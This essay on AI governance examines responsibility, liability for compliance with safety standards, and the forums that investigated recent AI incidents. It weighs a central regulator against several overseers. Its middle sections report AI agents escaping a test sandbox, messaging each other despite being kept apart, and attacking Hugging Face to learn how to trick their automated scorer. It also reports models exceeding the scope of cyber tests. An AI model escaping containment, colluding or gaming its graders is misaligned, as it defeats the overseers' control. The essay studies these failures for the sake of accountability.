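It is hard to hold anyone accountable for a result that many people contributed to. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Each contributor may have done too little, or known too little, to deserve blame for the whole. The problem has already arisen in AI testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during hacking evaluations, all of which the same outside partner had built.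 Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. Either company could have checked the connection, and each may have expected the other to.

A government body can be one of the many parties that contribute to a safety failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the tests in which Mythos 5 targeted outsiders. The British institute had deliberately enabled internet access, which was its usual practice at the time, and the model went beyond the test's scope in nine of 43 runs. The institute has since changed that practice.

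Bovens lists four ways to assign responsibility within an organisation. A forum can hold the organisation itself to account, or the person at the top, or every member equally, or each member for their own part. The first two don't work for a loose group of developers, evaluators and regulators, which has no legal existence and no head. Blaming everyone equally would treat a small evaluator like the company that built the model. That leaves holding each body to account for its own part, which is practical only if the group has written down beforehand who does what.

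Such a group also has to persuade people to accept its rules. The legal scholar Julia Black, in *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* (2008), treats a rule-maker as legitimate if the people concerned accept its right to govern. They may accept it because the rule-maker has a proper legal basis, represents them, has just aims or writes rules that work. Different audiences care about different grounds, so a body that satisfies one audience may lose another. Developers' researchers can plausibly claim that they write standards that work, but the public never chose these researchers. Replacing half of them with elected officials would make the committee more representative but might make its technical rules worse.

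### When everyone complied

Suppose developers, evaluators and a regulator agree on a test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon. A developer runs the test correctly, an outside evaluator repeats it, and the regulator checks both results. The model passes, but then helps someone cause an outbreak through a step the test left out. Every party followed the standard, and everyone who agreed to it can point out that the others did too.

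The authors should at least have to say whether anyone had warned them about the omission and why they left it in place. They can do this only if they recorded who proposed each part of the test and who objected to it. Who should pay for the harm is a separate question, and it depends largely on whether the developer can use its compliance as a defence.

American courts have long been reluctant to let an industry's usual practice settle whether a company took enough care. In 1928 two tugs without working radio receivers missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Few tug owners supplied receivers at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. Courts also usually treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence of sufficient care but not proof of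 it, unless the legislature has given it more weight. EU product liability law excuses a producer if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect, but an incomplete requirement would rarely cause one.

A simple calculation shows what a complete defence would do to a developer's incentives. Suppose a model that meets the standard still has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 billion in damage, and the developer could halve that chance by spending another $10 million. The reduction in expected damage is

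0.005 × $5 billion = $25 million,

so the precaution is worth taking. If compliance is a complete defence, the developer would not have to pay for the damage, so it has no financial reason to spend the $10 million. If compliance is only evidence, and the developer expects to lose half of such cases, the precaution saves it $12.5 million and is still worthwhile. This assumes that the developer could pay the $5 billion, which many companies could not.

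Compliance arguably deserves some weight. A developer that gets no legal credit for following a costly standard has less reason to adopt one voluntarily, and a jury that has just heard about a disaster may think it was easier to foresee than it was. Treating compliance as evidence allows for both concerns. But it should count for little if the developer knew about a danger the standard missed, because otherwise companies would do best to meet the standard and keep quiet about its gaps.

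Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would give developers less protection. Under *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its August 2026 blueprint for federal law, compliance would create no immunity and no presumption against liability. Private verifiers could have some legal protection while government examiners were checking the same risks, but would lose it as the public came to rely on them. This puts liability on whoever does the checks the public relies on, although a small verifier could never pay for a catastrophe.

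### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most closely examined AI incident so far began as a safety test. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out attacks and confined them to an environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. The models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test.

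The agents had also found a way to communicate, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They were trying to trick the automated scorer into passing them, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

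California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report any of this. KQED explains that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Reports go to a state office, with no duty to tell the public. When KQED published its article in July, only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had disclosed that a model had escaped containment. Outsiders could not tell whether the other developers had avoided such failures or kept them private.

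### Four forums, four sets of powers

Wijk and Cotra work for the evaluator METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety organisation. OpenAI invited them in for two days at the end of July, then twice more in August after they pointed out gaps in the data, for a total of six days. The company had no duty to allow the investigation, yet it shared more than a thousand transcripts.

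OpenAI also chose the dates the investigators could examine. The scope left out earlier incidents, a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans for preventing a repeat. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, though the investigators could say whether anything important was missing. They took no payment but received about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

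In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. METR faces this pressure because it needs developers' goodwill to see their records, and donors cannot provide that access. Lack of money does not explain it, since METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

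State attorneys general do not depend on that goodwill. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 24 August Alabama issued a subpoena, a legal order to provide evidence (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). California sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the company broke its own policies. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

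California wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices at issue (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A company spokesperson replied that the state was singling OpenAI out for a challenge that every major laboratory had identified. The tugs' owner could have made a similar argument about their lack of radios. If every laboratory has the problem, a court may conclude that it is unavoidable or that the industry has been slow to take precautions.

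So far these are allegations, and even a subpoena does not guarantee an answer. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state. A court can now decide what the company must hand over, which nobody could do for METR.

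The Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) describes an inquiry into possible breaches of consumer protection law, with requests for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. The FTC is relying on its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices. That power suits cases where a company promised more safety than it delivered, but it would be harder to use against a company that promised little.

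The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. It had already asked them how they contain and test their models. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) notes that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the AI Act. The Commission also could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until 2 August, about three weeks after the break-in.

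| Forum | Can it demand answers? | What it judges | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research | No | What the agents did and why | Publicity |
| California | Yes, by subpoena | Whether OpenAI broke state law | Penalties and orders from a court |
| Federal Trade Commission | Yes, by subpoena | Whether conduct was unfair or deceptive | Binding orders, usually after litigation or a settlement |
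| European Commission | Yes, where the AI Act applies | Whether the company met its duties under the Act | Fines and limits on sales in the EU |

Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes, in which an actor may have to answer to several forums that apply different criteria. OpenAI has a reason to be candid with METR, whose work may help prevent another incident, but anything METR publishes can also help California's lawyers. American aviation deals with this conflict by separating the investigation of a crash from decisions about liability, but AI has no equivalent arrangement. The National Transportation Safety Board can compel evidence after a crash, but it does not decide who is liable, and the law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

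### Outside review by consent

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much an outsider can achieve without legal power. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. In May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version as its updated review had anticipated, apparently because of criticism alone.

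In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

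Anthropic did not use its veto or redact anything, even though the review was unflattering, and that counts in its favour. But such a record depends on a company's choices, and a company that wanted to bury a review could agree to the same terms.

METR obtained better terms for a second review in November. It saw extensive non-public data and could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected METR's findings. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Greater access led to a more specific disagreement. Anthropic still decides what its threshold means and what to do when a model reaches it. METR can explain and judge those decisions but cannot impose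 consequences.

### The case for one authority

A central authority could settle that disagreement. Anthropic would submit its evidence, METR could submit its own, and an official would decide whether the model had crossed the line. If the official was wrong, a court could review the decision, and legislators could summon the official to explain it. If everyone complied and harm still followed, the public would know who had approved the standard. None of the voluntary arrangements among developers offers this.

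An authority could also act before harm occurred, whereas California sued four months after the break-in. Under ARI's blueprint, senior federal officials could immediately halt a model's development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

A central authority would also stop developers from switching to a more lenient supervisor, as Countrywide did, because it would cover everyone selling in the market. For the same reason, it would ease the competitive pressure to test less. If it received every incident report, it could notice a pattern early, such as the containment failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute.

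Even some developers want more central power. Dario Amodei opposes a general pause, but his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines American legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators based inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor, so that evaluators could examine the stronger model first.

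Both plans cover what happens inside a laboratory. This is essential because the models that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so a power that applied only to releases would have come too late.

ARI's plan is more detailed about who sets the standard. The government would write minimum requirements for covered developers' safety frameworks in five areas: chemical, biological, nuclear and related weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research; harmful manipulation; and models acting outside human control. Developers could advise on the requirements but not write them. The plan would cover only companies that train a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. Each company would name an officer responsible for its framework, so a forum would have a specific person to question.

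The European Commission already has a version of these powers for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model on the EU market or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. EU courts can review these decisions. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, and the planned investigations would be an early test, so there is no record yet of whether it can use them quickly or well.

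### The case for several

A central authority's mistakes would bind everyone. If it required a poor test, every developer and evaluator would miss the same problems. ARI would reply that its standards are a minimum, so states and companies could do more. That answers the objection when the authority requires too little, but it is less convincing when the authority mistakenly forbids a useful method or requires a harmful one. The British institute made this kind of mistake when it allowed internet access in its tests, and the damage would have been greater if every evaluator had been required to do the same.

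A central authority also gives a government a single body to take over, as happened with Poland's judicial council. A government that controlled the only AI authority could favour developers that supported it, or approve a dangerous model for military use. In the United States, ARI writes, the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". A statute with stated criteria and court review would make such decisions easier to challenge, but a legislature can rewrite the statute, as Poland's did.

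Nguyen and colleagues warn that a single authority with access to every leading developer's unreleased models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for espionage. Splitting access among evaluators would limit what one breach could reveal, but it would give attackers more places to attack.

The most practical objection to a central authority is that no government has worldwide reach. An American authority could not halt training in China, and the European Commission cannot stop a Californian laboratory from building a model. Nguyen and colleagues expect allied governments to resist accepting an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear sites only where states have agreed to it, and it refers serious breaches to the UN Security Council. A global authority able to stop a model would need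 more power than states have given nuclear inspectors.

These objections are weaker within one country than between countries. A national legislature can create an authority, fund it and make it answer to courts, so the case for a central authority is strong where the alternative is a group of companies judging themselves. Internationally, at least for now, the choice is between having several authorities and having none with real power.

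### A public backstop with separate judgment below it

Some designs keep several judges but put a public authority behind them. ARI's blueprint does this in three phases:

1. Government examiners check every developer.
2. For each area of risk, the developer also chooses an accredited private verifier, and the government continues its own examination.
3. Once enough good verifiers exist, two of them examine the developer. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

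The government would always decide for itself whether a framework is good enough. It would also carry out some examinations itself in every area, so that its staff could repeat a verifier's work and recognise poor work. Developers' fees would go through a fund that the regulator controls, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one company. A marked difference between two examinations would prompt a review, so that the regulator could learn from the disagreement instead of averaging the results. Having the government assign verifiers resembles the Gujarat experiment.

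This design handles the problem of many hands fairly well. The government answers for the standard, the developer for its model and its conduct, and each verifier for its own examination. If everyone complied and people were still harmed, legislators would question the regulator about the gap in the standard, and victims could still sue the developer.

Two of its rules could cause trouble. When people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI would halt development or release until they resolve the dispute. Anyone with standing to raise a dispute could then temporarily stop a model, and even honest evaluators sometimes raise false alarms. The blueprint would need to specify whose objections count and how long they last. ARI would also require each revision of the standards to keep at least the previous margin of safety. This prevents companies from weakening the rules under pressure, but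 nobody can yet measure that margin for most AI dangers, so officials may hesitate to drop a test that has stopped being useful.

Nguyen and colleagues would instead divide the work by function. Neutral money, with none from AI companies, would pay for the standards that define what counts as safe. Industry would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a public purpose would run the evaluations. Developers would promise both money and access in multi-year agreements, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad report. That would help an organisation in METR's position, but somebody would have to enforce the agreements. Nguyen and colleagues would also reserve seats for allied governments, which might make other countries more willing to accept the findings.

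Between countries, the last resort has to be each government's own law. Regulators could agree on a common minimum, share incident reports and repeat one another's tests, while each kept the power to block a model in its own market. A developer that wanted to sell in all of those markets would have to meet the strictest regulator's requirements. This pressure would not apply to models built only for internal use, because their developers would not need permission to sell them. Other countries would have to rely on the government where the developer operates to stop such a model.
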